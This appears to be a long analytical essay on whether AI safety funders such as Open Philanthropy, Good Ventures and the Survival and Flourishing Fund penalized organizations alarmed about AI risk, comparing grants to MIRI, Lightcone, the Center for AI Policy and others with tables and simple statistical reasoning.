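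In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz said he generally believed that the areas were all valuable in expectation. When people attributed the decision to fear of bad publicity, he called that too narrow and said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all scarcer than money. One of his examples was a 2019 Good Ventures grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city held the grant against him.

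The experience helps explain why he didn't leave the choices to others. He had once proposed funding an independent regranter, which would take responsibility for unusual grants. His team told him this was naive because critics would hold him responsible anyway.

He also objected to the rationalists, the community interested in improving human reasoning that formed around LessWrong. In his view, they were willing to welcome people with fringe opinions as long as those people were right about something unpopular. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to let it sort the good grants from the bad, and his own attempts had failed, so he had made the exclusion broad. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, "even if it seems to have positive EV", meaning even if supporting it would do more good than harm on average.

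Habryka thought "exiting areas" was a misleading description of the policy. He called it a blacklist, because an organization connected with certain ideas or people could lose support for work that Good Ventures still wanted to fund. Lightcone, for example, worked on AI safety but could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. Moskovitz replied that the policy had needed to be broad, which concedes much of Habryka's point.

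Many pessimistic organizations have ties to the rationalist community. MIRI's staff, for example, had a large part in creating LessWrong. Donors who leave the community will therefore withdraw money from pessimists more often than from others, without reacting to anyone's estimate of the danger. In that case community ties are a confounder, although they are hard to separate from risk estimates when the community is held together partly by the belief that AI will probably be catastrophic.

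Moskovitz didn't give pessimism as a reason for refusing. He wrote that AI safety deserved more of his scarce time and attention, which suggests he wasn't trying to get away from warnings about AI. The closest he came to complaining about alarm was his fear that research on the moral status of AI systems would make people think the case for AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He didn't say that anyone was overstating the danger.

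Some of the restrictions lasted little more than a year. In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations on the moral status of AI systems. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run strategy, case by case. He thought the practical effect would be modest, because Open Philanthropy was by then working more with other donors. Berger didn't mention the rationalist community or the animal work.

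### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied the United States Congress for strict AI laws, including a licensing system for developers. It spoke openly about catastrophic risk, and its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years. It closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money.

The center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had spoken and written to several AI safety donors but said he was still confused about why they had declined. They told him that other opportunities seemed more valuable, without explaining how they had compared them. He also mentioned that his co-founder, Thomas Larsen, had left in 2024, less than a year after the center opened. Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and wanted to do other work. Green-Lowe accepted that the departure counted against the center, but thought donors had given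 it too much weight.

At least one major donor said it tried to estimate how much good a proposed law would do if it passed, and then how close the law had come to passing. Green-Lowe did not see why this favored other groups, because he thought the center's laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. By this method, a 1 percent chance of passing a law worth 100 units is as valuable as a 20 percent chance of passing a law worth 5. The comparison therefore depends on the donor's relevance judgment about how much safer strict licensing would make the world.

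According to the center, one reason other donors refused was that they had heard from third parties that it was not a valuable funding opportunity. A well-informed third party can be a good source, but Green-Lowe couldn't reply to criticisms nobody would repeat to him. He wrote that he would probably have accepted a refusal if a funder had told him whom the center had offended or which of its proposals were unrealistic.

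One commenter advised small donors to be wary because funders usually know more than the public does and have strong incentives to keep criticism of an applicant private. If the only obstacle had been that many funders can't easily pay for political advocacy, the commenter would have expected some of them to recommend the center to other donors or praise it in public. The commenter's list of those that had declined to support it included MIRI, which is unlikely to have objected to alarm about AI.

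A former staff member of the center later published an account of its closure. The writer at first thought that funders opposed advocacy in general, but gave more weight to the center's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. The center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and its founders had disagreed about strategy. The writer still thought that funders set too high a bar for advocacy because they feared it would make AI a partisan issue. Tax law was another obstacle, since gifts to groups that mainly lobby aren't deductible in the United States and many foundations can't make them.

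The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the center more than once. Before the center closed, an Open Philanthropy staff member, writing in a personal capacity, said it was doing good work so far and improving quickly, though it had less of a track record than others. The staff member added that personally liking a project was not enough to meet Open Philanthropy's bar, and that Open Philanthropy was sometimes the wrong funder even for projects its staff liked.

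### Lightcone Infrastructure

That commenter contrasted the silence about the Center for AI Policy with what Eli Rose had written about Lightcone. Rose worked on Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, which tries to bring people and knowledge into fields that address catastrophic risks, and had handled several of the team's earlier grants to Lightcone. People have cited Rose's statement as proof that Open Philanthropy thought well of Lightcone's work when it refused to fund Lightcone.

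Rose wrote that Open Philanthropy had not reached a final decision on Lightcone that year when Good Ventures withdrew. Rose wasn't sure whether Open Philanthropy would otherwise have continued the funding, or how much it would have given. Lightcone therefore lost the support because Good Ventures chose to leave the area.

Rose personally regarded the team's survey results as good evidence that LessWrong and a related forum had greatly influenced careers and research in AI safety. The team had surveyed people it considered to be doing the most promising work on catastrophic risks, about 200 in 2020 and 350 in 2023. Rose also thought that people who shared Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably consider it among their best options for a donation.

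The surveys behind the assessment were poor at detecting harm because they went to people who had stayed in the field. Rose also suspected that extra money loses value faster for an online forum, where users supply most of the content, than for many other grantees, perhaps three to ten times faster. Rose called that figure "very made-up" and admitted to feeling less affinity with Lightcone than some of its other defenders did. These criticisms make the praise more believable, and they show that a fuller review could have led to a smaller grant even if the donor had stayed.

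### Silence and published rationales

Funders have practical reasons to say little. The Open Philanthropy staff member who liked the Center for AI Policy wrote that an increasingly adversarial environment limited how open the funder could be without undermining its partners. Moskovitz chose to explain less because he thought people in effective altruism, the movement behind much of this funding, treated each explanation as an opening for further attacks. Silence can also protect applicants, who may prefer an unexplained refusal to a public list of their faults.

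The Long-Term Future Fund used to be much more open about its grant decisions. In April 2020 it gave MIRI $100,000 for general support, and Helen Toner, one of its managers, explained the decision in two paragraphs (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020).

Toner said MIRI was hard to evaluate because much of its public work didn't fit within an existing discipline, much of the case for that work depended on hypotheses about how AI research would develop, and much of its other research was private. She still thought there was enough evidence of good work to justify support. She cited the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires and signs that established outside reviewers could rate MIRI's work very highly. She thought the best of these signs was that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted one of its decision theory papers.

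Toner's rationale separates doubts about quality, relevance and secrecy, which a refusal without reasons would not do. The fund made the grant despite all three doubts. She didn't mention MIRI's estimate of the danger or explain why the grant was $100,000.

She was specific enough for readers to argue with her. One objected that a single accepted paper in a couple of years was a very low bar for an organization, since many doctoral students did better alone. Others replied that the journal reportedly accepted about 5 percent of submissions and had ranked fourth in a poll of general philosophy journals, so few students would publish there.

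The fund did not treat public output as essential for other applicants either. In the same round, Matt Wage praised Rethink Priorities for publishing often, because readers could soon tell whether its research was good and stop supporting it if not. But Habryka, then also a fund manager, recommended $40,000 for a researcher with little public work, mainly because of excellent references.

A year earlier, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, Habryka explained a smaller grant to MIRI and one to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. The amounts didn't match his opinions of the two groups.

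| Grantee | Habryka's opinion | Need for money | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | One of the most competent teams working to improve the long-term future | Already well funded | $50,000 |
| CFAR | Large past impact, but doubts that it would continue after founding staff had left | Might have to let go of much of its staff | $150,000 |

The grant amounts did not reflect how highly Habryka rated the two organizations. The fund gave CFAR three times as much, but he was much more critical of it. He thought the money would make a bigger difference at CFAR because it had skipped its usual fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute.

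His case for MIRI also depended partly on the support it had from people and organizations he trusted, including Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had increased its support mainly because of one very positive review, so the two funders' decisions were not independent.

Habryka disclosed that LessWrong was receiving operational support from CFAR, which technically made him a CFAR employee. He said he felt free to criticize CFAR as an organization but was slightly hesitant to be harsh about individuals who worked in the same building. According to *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, when the vote of a manager with a potential conflict had mattered to a decision, the fund described the conflict in its published rationale, and sometimes a less involved manager added a second assessment.

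The rationales covered only grants that the fund made, and in 2019 the manager most enthusiastic about a grant wrote its rationale. Readers could learn what doubts managers had about the grants they funded, but not which doubts led them to reject other applications.

### Testing a stated rationale

A funder's reason for refusing is more believable if the funder gave it before the decision, because it can't be an excuse invented afterward. Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of its MIRI grant, the fullest published rationale in the field, set conditions for future support. The donors who refused to fund the Center for AI Policy apparently gave their reasons only after they had decided.

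The order of events can also weaken an outsider's explanation. AI Safety Camp is a program that helps people begin AI safety research. A forum user claimed that Open Philanthropy could not fund it without committing political suicide, because of one leader's public stances. Rose, who had evaluated the program and by then led the capacity-building team, replied that the leadership's part in protests by the group Stop AI had not been a factor, and that Open Philanthropy had refused the grant before the post the user cited. The post therefore can't have caused the refusal, but the leader could have held the same opinions earlier. The dates alone don't rule out those opinions as a reason, and the rest of the explanation depends on Rose's word.

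A specific reason is more useful than a general one because people can check it. "Other opportunities seem more valuable" is true of almost every refusal by a funder with a limited budget, and would be just as true if the funder had marked the applicant down for being alarmed about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's complaints about particular MIRI papers were specific enough for mathematicians to examine. On AI Safety Camp, Rose said specifically what didn't cause the refusal, but not what did.

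Readers can also check whether a funder's stated reason applies to organizations it supports. For example, the general risk of political advocacy could not have explained why Open Philanthropy refused the Center for AI Policy, because it had already funded advocacy by the Institute for Progress and the policy analyst Sam Hammond. The staff member who discussed those grantees said they had strong records of communicating with policymakers, which would be a better explanation. If a funder cited secrecy when it refused a pessimistic organization but supported equally secretive moderate ones, an outsider would have good reason to suspect another motive.

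This test has to allow for differences in how large areas are and how much attention they take. Good Ventures said its leaders lacked time for the areas it left, yet it kept funding much larger programs. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a small, controversial area can take more of a donor's attention than a large one that nobody complains about.

Explanations for a refusal can also be tested against what the funder does later. If Good Ventures had run short of attention, it might be expected to return to some areas when the pressure eased, as it did in 2025. But a change in the political climate or in Moskovitz's opinions could also have led it to return, so the return doesn't distinguish well between these explanations. Habryka's account has a mixed record. In 2024 he guessed that Redwood Research could not get Open Philanthropy's money if it applied, though he said he was quite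 uncertain. By 2026 the renamed funder had made a large commitment to Redwood. He was describing the policy at the time, so the later grant doesn't prove him wrong about 2024, but it suggests that any such restriction on Redwood did not last. The funding of MIRI is harder to use as a test because Moskovitz made his 2026 gift outside the usual channel.

Finally, an AI safety funder would find it embarrassing to say that it had refused a group for being too worried about AI, so a polite explanation that doesn't mention alarm is weak evidence that alarm played no part. A public denial is stronger evidence, because the person could have stayed silent. Suppose an observer thinks it 30 percent likely that the protests counted against AI Safety Camp, and that a staff member would publicly deny this 10 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false, and otherwise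 say nothing. A denial would lower the observer's estimate to about 10 percent, while silence would raise it only to 39 percent. The silence about the Center for AI Policy should likewise count for little, unless funders often praise good organizations that they turn down.

Moskovitz publicly admitted things that most donors would hide, including that he was giving up on grants he expected to do good and that he disliked some of the people his money had helped. He would therefore have had less reason to hide a dislike of high risk estimates, so his not mentioning one is stronger evidence that he had none than the same omission in a formal notice would be.

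Grants raise the same problem. A funder persuaded by a frightening forecast would probably prefer to cite the organization's track record. Toner cited MIRI's track record, although nothing suggests that she was concealing anything. Habryka was more open in 2019. He wrote in a published rationale that MIRI's staff had worked on AI risk when funding, status and a stable social life were all easier to find elsewhere. He saw this as a strong sign of integrity, and it made him more willing to trust decisions of theirs that he couldn't follow. He was rewarding persistence in an unpopular cause, which is close to rewarding alarm.

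## Comparisons between grantees, between funders and over time

Outsiders can also set aside what funders say and compare what they paid. Ideally, they would compare two grantees whose only relevant difference is how alarmed they are about AI. If two laboratories did equally good and relevant work, published equally openly and asked for the same amount, a difference between their grants would suggest that the funder was reacting to their warnings. But AI safety has few organizations, and hardly any two are that similar. Comparing one organization's funding in different years, or its treatment by different funders, removes some differences and introduces others.

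### Nine organizations

Even deciding whether a funder supported an organization can be hard. Conjecture is a London company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, has warned publicly that the race to build superintelligence threatens human extinction. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* records $457,380 in October 2022 for the office space and operations of MATS, which mentors new alignment researchers. Its *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records a further $245,000 in April 2023 for another London extension of the program.

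An aggregator page, Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, lists two smaller grants to Conjecture, from May 2023 and June 2025. The funders' pages confirm both. Open Philanthropy gave $223,569 for Conjecture to host ARENA, which teaches machine learning to people interested in AI safety. Good Ventures lists $223,134 for a four-week course teaching twenty people to secure advanced AI systems.

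The four grants total about $1.15 million, and none paid for Conjecture's own research. A dataset could therefore accurately record Conjecture either as a pessimistic organization that Open Philanthropy funded four times or as one whose research these grants did not fund. The grants are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy avoided alarmed people in general, since a funder worried about Leahy's influence would have had good reason not to let his company host newcomers to the field. But they are weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of Conjecture's research.

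The table covers nine organizations. The first four have leaders who have expressed alarm about AI in public.

| Organization | Support from Open Philanthropy | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Explanations other than alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | About $14.8 million, 2016–2020 | $1,607,000 | Doubts about its research, secrecy, other donors |
| Conjecture | About $1.15 million, 2022–2025, all for training | None listed | A company that can also raise money from investors |
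| Center for AI Policy | None | None listed; closed in 2025 | Inexperience, legal limits on paying for lobbying |
| AI Safety Camp | Refused | $200,000 | Open Philanthropy gave no specific reason |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | At least $7.5 million in 2022–2023, later none | $1,311,000 | Good Ventures' withdrawal from the rationalist community |
| AI Impacts | $150,000 in 2018 and 2020, after a first grant in 2016 | None listed | Small size |
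| Alignment Research Center | Earlier support | None listed | Avoids conflicts of interest |
| METR | Mostly avoided its money | $548,000 | Avoids conflicts of interest |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | None listed | Rapid growth in the funder's budget |

The comparison between MIRI and Redwood looks most like evidence of a penalty, because Open Philanthropy stopped funding MIRI and the funder's successor promised Redwood tens of millions of dollars. But Redwood runs experiments on AI systems, while MIRI now mainly writes for the public and policymakers, so a funder could prefer Redwood for that reason alone. Two funders reached opposite decisions about AI Safety Camp. Three evaluators on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's freedom track accounted for the group's entire $200,000.

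The table leaves out leaders' percentage estimates because people attach them to different events. One person may mean extinction and another a permanent loss of control. Some estimates are also conditional. In the book that MIRI promoted in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. A reader who put that risk at 95 percent, but thought there was only a 60 percent chance that anyone would build it, would put the overall risk at 57 percent. Someone who assumed it would certainly be built could also report 57 percent. Their estimates would look identical in the table, even though they disagree sharply about how hard it is to make AI safe.

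A group that is openly alarmed about AI risk and has an ordinary publication record would be an especially useful comparison, because secrecy couldn't explain a funder's refusal to support it. MIRI has come closer to this since about 2022, when it began to produce governance papers, a draft international agreement and a bestselling book. But it stopped concentrating on technical research at about the same time, so a comparison with its earlier years can't separate the effect of publishing more from the effect of changing its focus.

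The opposite comparison would be with a group that is less alarmed than MIRI but has an equally unusual agenda. The Alignment Research Center is a good candidate because its theoretical research is also unusual and Christiano is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. If Open Philanthropy had refused the center a grant, an unusual agenda would seem enough to explain MIRI's difficulties, whereas generous funding would suggest that alarm mattered more. The center mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money, so this comparison can't be made.

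AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about advanced AI, received its grants through MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 over two years to renew its support from December 2016, and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* records another $50,000 in November 2020. Both amounts are far smaller than MIRI's grants from the same years, but they probably reflect the size of AI Impacts more than anyone's opinion of its work.

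Such arrangements also make totals unreliable. Open Philanthropy's published awards to MIRI add up to $14,756,250, including $150,000 for stipends to help programmers move into AI safety. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy. Money for AI Impacts could explain part of the nearly $1.2 million difference, but probably not all of it.

### Four pessimists and four moderates

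Suppose an analyst overcame these problems and found four pessimistic and four moderate organizations of similar quality. The funder had backed one of the pessimists (25 percent) and three of the moderates (75 percent). Fisher's exact test calculates how often a gap at least this large would appear if chance alone had decided which four of the eight organizations got money.

There are 70 ways to choose four groups from eight. One includes no pessimists, and sixteen include exactly one, since there are four ways to choose the pessimist and four ways to choose the three moderates. A random choice would therefore favor the moderates at least this strongly with probability 17/70, or about 0.24.

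The result can also change substantially if the analyst records one group differently. If the funded pessimist resembled Conjecture, the analyst might decide that money for hosting a training course doesn't count. The funder would then have backed none of the four pessimists and three of the four moderates. Only four of the 56 ways to choose three groups from eight contain no pessimists, so the probability would fall to 4/56, or about 0.07, close to the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

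A test this small would also miss most real penalties. Suppose a funder's attitude gives each moderate a 75 percent chance of a grant and each pessimist a 25 percent chance. With four groups of each kind, the result reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if every moderate is funded and every pessimist is rejected. The chance of that is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10 percent, so the test would miss even this severe penalty about nine times out of ten.

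More organizations would help. With the same proportions, the probability would be about 0.07 for eight groups of each kind and 0.02 for twelve. But it would be hard to find twelve pessimistic organizations that work on comparable projects and have all applied to the same funder.

The test also assumes that the groups' results are independent, which isn't true when a single decision affects several groups. Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 cut off organizations for reasons they shared, so counting each loss separately would count one decision several times. Even a very small probability would rule out only chance, and differences in secrecy, relevance or community ties could still explain the gap.

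### MIRI's grants while it kept research private

Following one organization over time avoids some of these problems, since MIRI in 2020 was more like MIRI in 2018 than like any other group. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI rose after MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy in November 2018, when it should have fallen if Open Philanthropy had penalized secrecy.

Open Philanthropy made the February 2019 grant of $2,652,500 three months after MIRI adopted the policy, while the 2017 grant still had well over a year to run. The total includes money that Open Philanthropy added in November 2019. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists research, a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships among the planned activities.

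Open Philanthropy's next grant, of $7,703,750, was nearly three times as large, and MIRI (2020) called the two-year award its largest to date. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* dates the grant to February 2020 but lists only $6,243,750, so relying on Good Ventures' database alone would understate it by about a fifth. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later dropped its partnership with Delo, and other funders replaced his contribution.

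Including what remained of the 2019 grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, roughly 60 percent of its predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had aimed for about half, so it now planned to pay a larger share of MIRI's costs at a time when outsiders could see very little of MIRI's work. This is good evidence that secrecy didn't reduce MIRI's support from its largest funder, although MIRI had lost at least one private donor over the same policy. Open Philanthropy may have seen work that the public couldn't, but its grant pages don't discuss this.

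The increases are also evidence that Open Philanthropy did not penalize alarm about AI risk, at least before 2021. It had known since 2016 that MIRI's estimate of the danger was high, and had treated that estimate as a reason to give.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the unusual procedure behind both grants. A small group of staff and trusted outside advisors read and discussed material submitted by several large grantees. Each member then voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. It explained that it had struggled to choose the right size for these grants or to understand each grantee well enough to oversee it, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were.

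Averaging a committee's proposed grants can hide a penalty or a reward for a grantee's views on risk. Suppose four members each propose $4 million for MIRI and a fifth proposes nothing because they dislike its pessimism. The average is $3.2 million, so that dislike has cut the grant by 20%. The funder could still truthfully report that the committee's combined judgments set the amount.

MIRI's share also depended on the other grantees. If those grantees had a bad year, members might have voted to give MIRI more money without thinking any better of it. The size of the 2019 and 2020 grants is therefore weaker evidence about MIRI's research than the 2016 decision, which was based on reviews of particular papers.

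### The gap after 2020

The 2020 grant was for two years, and Open Philanthropy's published records show no later one. A simple explanation would be that MIRI became too alarming. Its leaders' public statements were bleak from 2022, and MIRI (2025) says it turned from technical research to "raising an alarm" around the same year.

Several other things changed at about the same time. In December 2020 MIRI admitted that its undisclosed research program was a disappointment. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million that year, when its team was largest, and fell to a low of $5.4 million in 2022 after it scaled back. In February 2022, about when the last grant would have run out, Open Philanthropy replaced the committee that had set MIRI's grants with two new teams. MIRI would have had to persuade different people, under a different procedure, to support work that was also changing.

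MIRI had also raised money elsewhere. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that a long-time supporter had promised about $15.6 million, by far the largest donation in its history, to be paid as $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million more in 2025. The annual payments alone covered between a third and a half of MIRI's spending. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given about $5.4 million over the years. MIRI later wrote that generous support in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser.

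| Explanation | 2019–2020: grants grew | 2022–2025: no known grant | 2026: Moskovitz gave $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for alarm | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Reward for alarm | Fits support, but not its growth | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Penalty for secrecy | Poor fit | Poor fit once MIRI had turned to public work | Good fit |
| Doubts about the research | Fits poorly unless opinions had improved | Good fit | No prediction, because MIRI's work had changed |
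| MIRI had enough money | No prediction | Good fit | Good fit, because MIRI was fundraising again |
| Donor became more worried | No prediction | Good fit if the change came late | Good fit |

Only a combination of the explanations in the table fits all three periods well. For example, Open Philanthropy could have trusted MIRI's secret research until it failed, while MIRI had enough money to manage without another grant. Moskovitz could then have chosen to support MIRI's new work. In this example, alarm would play no part in the first two periods and might matter in the third.

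The gap is weak evidence that the funder penalized alarm, though it looks much like a penalty to an observer who knows nothing else. Suppose the observer thinks it 50 percent likely that the funder penalized alarm after 2021. If it did, the chance of no grant was perhaps 95 percent. If it didn't, the chance might still be 80 percent, because MIRI's main research program had failed, its old committee had gone and it had money from other donors. Learning that there was no grant should therefore raise the observer's estimate only to about 54 percent.

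### Who applies

A grant database doesn't show whether MIRI asked Open Philanthropy for more money after 2020. If MIRI didn't ask, the gap in grants doesn't reflect a decision by the funder. More generally, if pessimistic and moderate groups make different choices about whether to apply, their success rates can differ even when the funder treats them alike.

Suppose there are ten pessimistic groups and ten moderate ones, and half of each kind are strong. The funder ignores their estimates of the risk, backs every strong applicant and refuses every weak one. All ten moderate groups apply, and five are funded. A rumor that the funder dislikes pessimism convinces four of the five weak pessimistic groups that they have no chance, so only the other six pessimistic groups apply. The funder backs five of those six, or 83 percent, and so seems to prefer pessimists.

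Suppose instead that private donors already support four of the five strong pessimistic groups, as MIRI's donors did after 2021. Those four don't apply, but the other strong group and all five weak ones do. The funder backs one of the six, or 17 percent, and seems to penalize pessimism even though its rule hasn't changed.

Counting every organization, including those that didn't apply, corrects the first comparison but not the second. In the first, the funder supports five of the ten pessimistic groups and five of the ten moderates. In the second, it supports one pessimistic group and five moderates, which still looks like a penalty. An analyst would have to know why each of the other groups didn't apply.

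A rumor that funders disfavor pessimistic groups can also create the pattern it describes. If strong pessimistic groups believe the rumor, few of them will apply, so few will appear in the database. Observers will take the missing grants as confirmation, and the groups will miss out on money they would have received if they had applied.

Some organizations also choose donors who suit them. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee said that the organization wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, many of which would fail, without exhaustively justifying each one. The employee thought that donors who preferred a known product should give MIRI less. A funder that requires detailed plans will probably receive fewer applications from such a group and reject more of them, whatever the group believes about AI.

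### The 2026 gift

MIRI planned to raise $6 million in December 2025 to reach its target of two years' reserves. It raised about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In January, according to MIRI, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to cover the rest. Moskovitz's $10 million came shortly afterward. It was more than MIRI spent in 2025 (about $7.1 million) and more than its largest grant from Open Philanthropy.

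MIRI's announcement gives no reason for the gift and doesn't mention whether MIRI had approached Moskovitz.

Moskovitz may have become more worried about AI. In *Change agents*, a Forbes India article from around the end of 2025, Cari Tuna said that as development sped up, "it might be hard for society and institutions to keep up". Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a November 2026 *New York Times* article reporting that Moskovitz had repeatedly worried on social media that AI was advancing too quickly for society to control. His worries included Anthropic, in which he was an early investor.

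These reports are evidence that Moskovitz is alarmed, but not that his view had changed by early 2026. The second appeared about ten months after the gift. The couple had also long been concerned about AI. They gave $1 million to reduce its risks about a decade earlier and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to Forbes India. Worry about the pace of AI is also a much weaker view than MIRI's, that the present course leads to everyone's death. Someone could hold the weaker view and still want the stronger one to be heard.

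Moskovitz's circumstances had changed too. He had explained the 2024 withdrawal partly by a shortage of time and energy, which may have eased when he stepped down as chief executive of his software company, Asana, in 2025. He also had more money to give away. Forbes India put his personal fortune at about $11 billion and the money in Good Ventures at about $10 billion, and noted that the couple were struggling to give their money away as fast as it grew. Relative to that wealth, $10 million was a small gift, so its size is weaker evidence of his enthusiasm than it would be from a poorer donor.

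Another possible explanation is that MIRI's activities changed. Its 2026 budget projected $3.2 million for outreach, more than for research or operations. Its research spending went mostly to governance, with a little for technical alignment work. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy had objected to a particular program of mathematics, so a donor who still agreed with that review could support MIRI's public campaign ten years later.

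The campaign had also produced results that outsiders could see. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. This evidence comes from MIRI and concerns attention, so it doesn't prove that the campaign reduced any risk, but donors can judge it more easily than undisclosed mathematics.

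Separating relevance from the level of risk is much harder when a funder pays for a warning. A funder could admire Northlight's proofs while ignoring its director's 90 percent estimate, but in MIRI's recent work the estimate is what the organization wants to communicate. Someone who thought superintelligence almost certainly harmless would see no value in persuading people that it will kill them, however well written the book was. Moskovitz's gift suggests that he takes the danger seriously. The amount doesn't show whether he gave because MIRI was alarmed or because he thought its campaign would work.

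The gift weakens one explanation for MIRI's earlier lack of support. In 2024 Moskovitz wanted to stop being responsible for the rationalist community, with which MIRI has close ties, but by 2026 those ties didn't stop him from supporting MIRI under his own name. He might have changed his mind about the community, or made an exception for a group whose work he valued. The gift isn't definite evidence of how Coefficient Giving's staff would judge an application, since they would apply their own standards.

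### MIRI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Funders are easiest to compare when they judge the same organization at the same time, and MIRI's funding in early 2020 comes fairly close to this. Within a few months, MIRI received its record grant from Open Philanthropy, $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on risks to humanity's survival. The Long-Term Future Fund gave twice as much as it had a year earlier, while the Berkeley charity gave half of the $600,000 MIRI had predicted. All three funders knew of MIRI's pessimism and could see that it published little, yet their grants differed in how they compared with earlier amounts or expectations. MIRI did not explain why the Berkeley grant was smaller than predicted.

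The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant of $1,607,000 came five years later, when MIRI was doing different work. MIRI may have applied to only one of the two funders, so this grant and the lack of announced Open Philanthropy grants since 2020 aren't enough to conclude that one funder tolerates alarm about AI risk and the other doesn't. The fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, had also supported MIRI for years. His direct gifts total about $1.6 million, in addition to almost $3.4 million that MIRI credits to the fund.

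The form of MIRI's grant affected its size. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund records, $1,392,000 was a pledge to match outside donations dollar for dollar by the end of 2025, and $215,000 was a Speculation Grant. MIRI described the whole $1.6 million as matching money. The fund's calculations gave a boost to applicants who accepted matching pledges, because each dollar pledged would bring in other people's money. MIRI's pledge was the largest in the round. Another applicant with the same ratings but no matching pledge might have received less.

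The distribution of support among the evaluators is more informative. The fund also calculated what an imaginary evaluator with everyone's average opinions would recommend.

| Organization | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Average evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |
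| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $210,000 | $78,000 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |

Three people on the freedom track provided 97 percent of MIRI's recommendation, the largest that track made. FAR AI, a safety research organization, received most of its money through the average evaluator, which suggests broader but milder approval. The zero in MIRI's row doesn't prove that most evaluators opposed it, because each evaluator could consider money others had already assigned. Those who liked MIRI may have seen little need to add to $1.56 million.

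The fund names two of the freedom track's three members. One of them, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, appears on MIRI's list of past donors with gifts of $25,010. The 2025 grant may therefore partly repeat an old opinion, though his earlier support doesn't make his judgment wrong. If one enthusiastic evaluator had been absent that year, MIRI could have received far less without any change in how the field's funders view alarm about AI risk.

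The fund's announcement of the results doesn't say whether Bourgon and Soares, the MIRI leaders who were evaluators on the main track, had to abstain from judging MIRI. The main track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, about 0.3 percent of its total. Since the process favors applicants that at least one evaluator strongly supports, two enthusiastic leaders voting freely for their own institute would probably have led to a larger recommendation. They may have abstained or held back. The other evaluators may also have left MIRI to the freedom track.

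Abstaining from rating MIRI wouldn't have removed all of Bourgon and Soares's influence. Evaluators discussed applications and adjusted their ratings as the round went on, so the two could still have affected colleagues' opinions of MIRI. They also judged organizations that competed with MIRI for the same money. The fund recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, including $251,000 from the main track, and half of the program's money was to pass through MIRI. That grant was for another project, but it connects MIRI to more of the round's money than its own row shows.

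## Records and experiments that could separate the explanations

Outsiders who compare past grants have to rely on decisions that funders made for other purposes. A funder could learn more by recording its evaluators' judgments of research quality and risk level separately, or by running an experiment on its evaluators. Some funders also hold records that would help outsiders if the funders or their evaluators released them.

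### Separate scores for quality and relevance

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, has reviewers score parts of a proposal separately. Until 2025 these parts were its significance, approach (the methods), innovation, investigators and environment. Each reviewer then gave an overall impact score, weighing the five parts as they saw fit.

Eblen and colleagues (2016) analyzed more than 123,700 applications from fiscal years 2010 to 2013 for the R01, NIH's standard research grant. The approach score was the best predictor of both the overall score and the chance of funding. Significance was a weaker predictor of both, and the other three scores were weaker still. NIH let reviewers decide how to weight the criteria, and the separate scores made it possible to see that method counted for more than importance.

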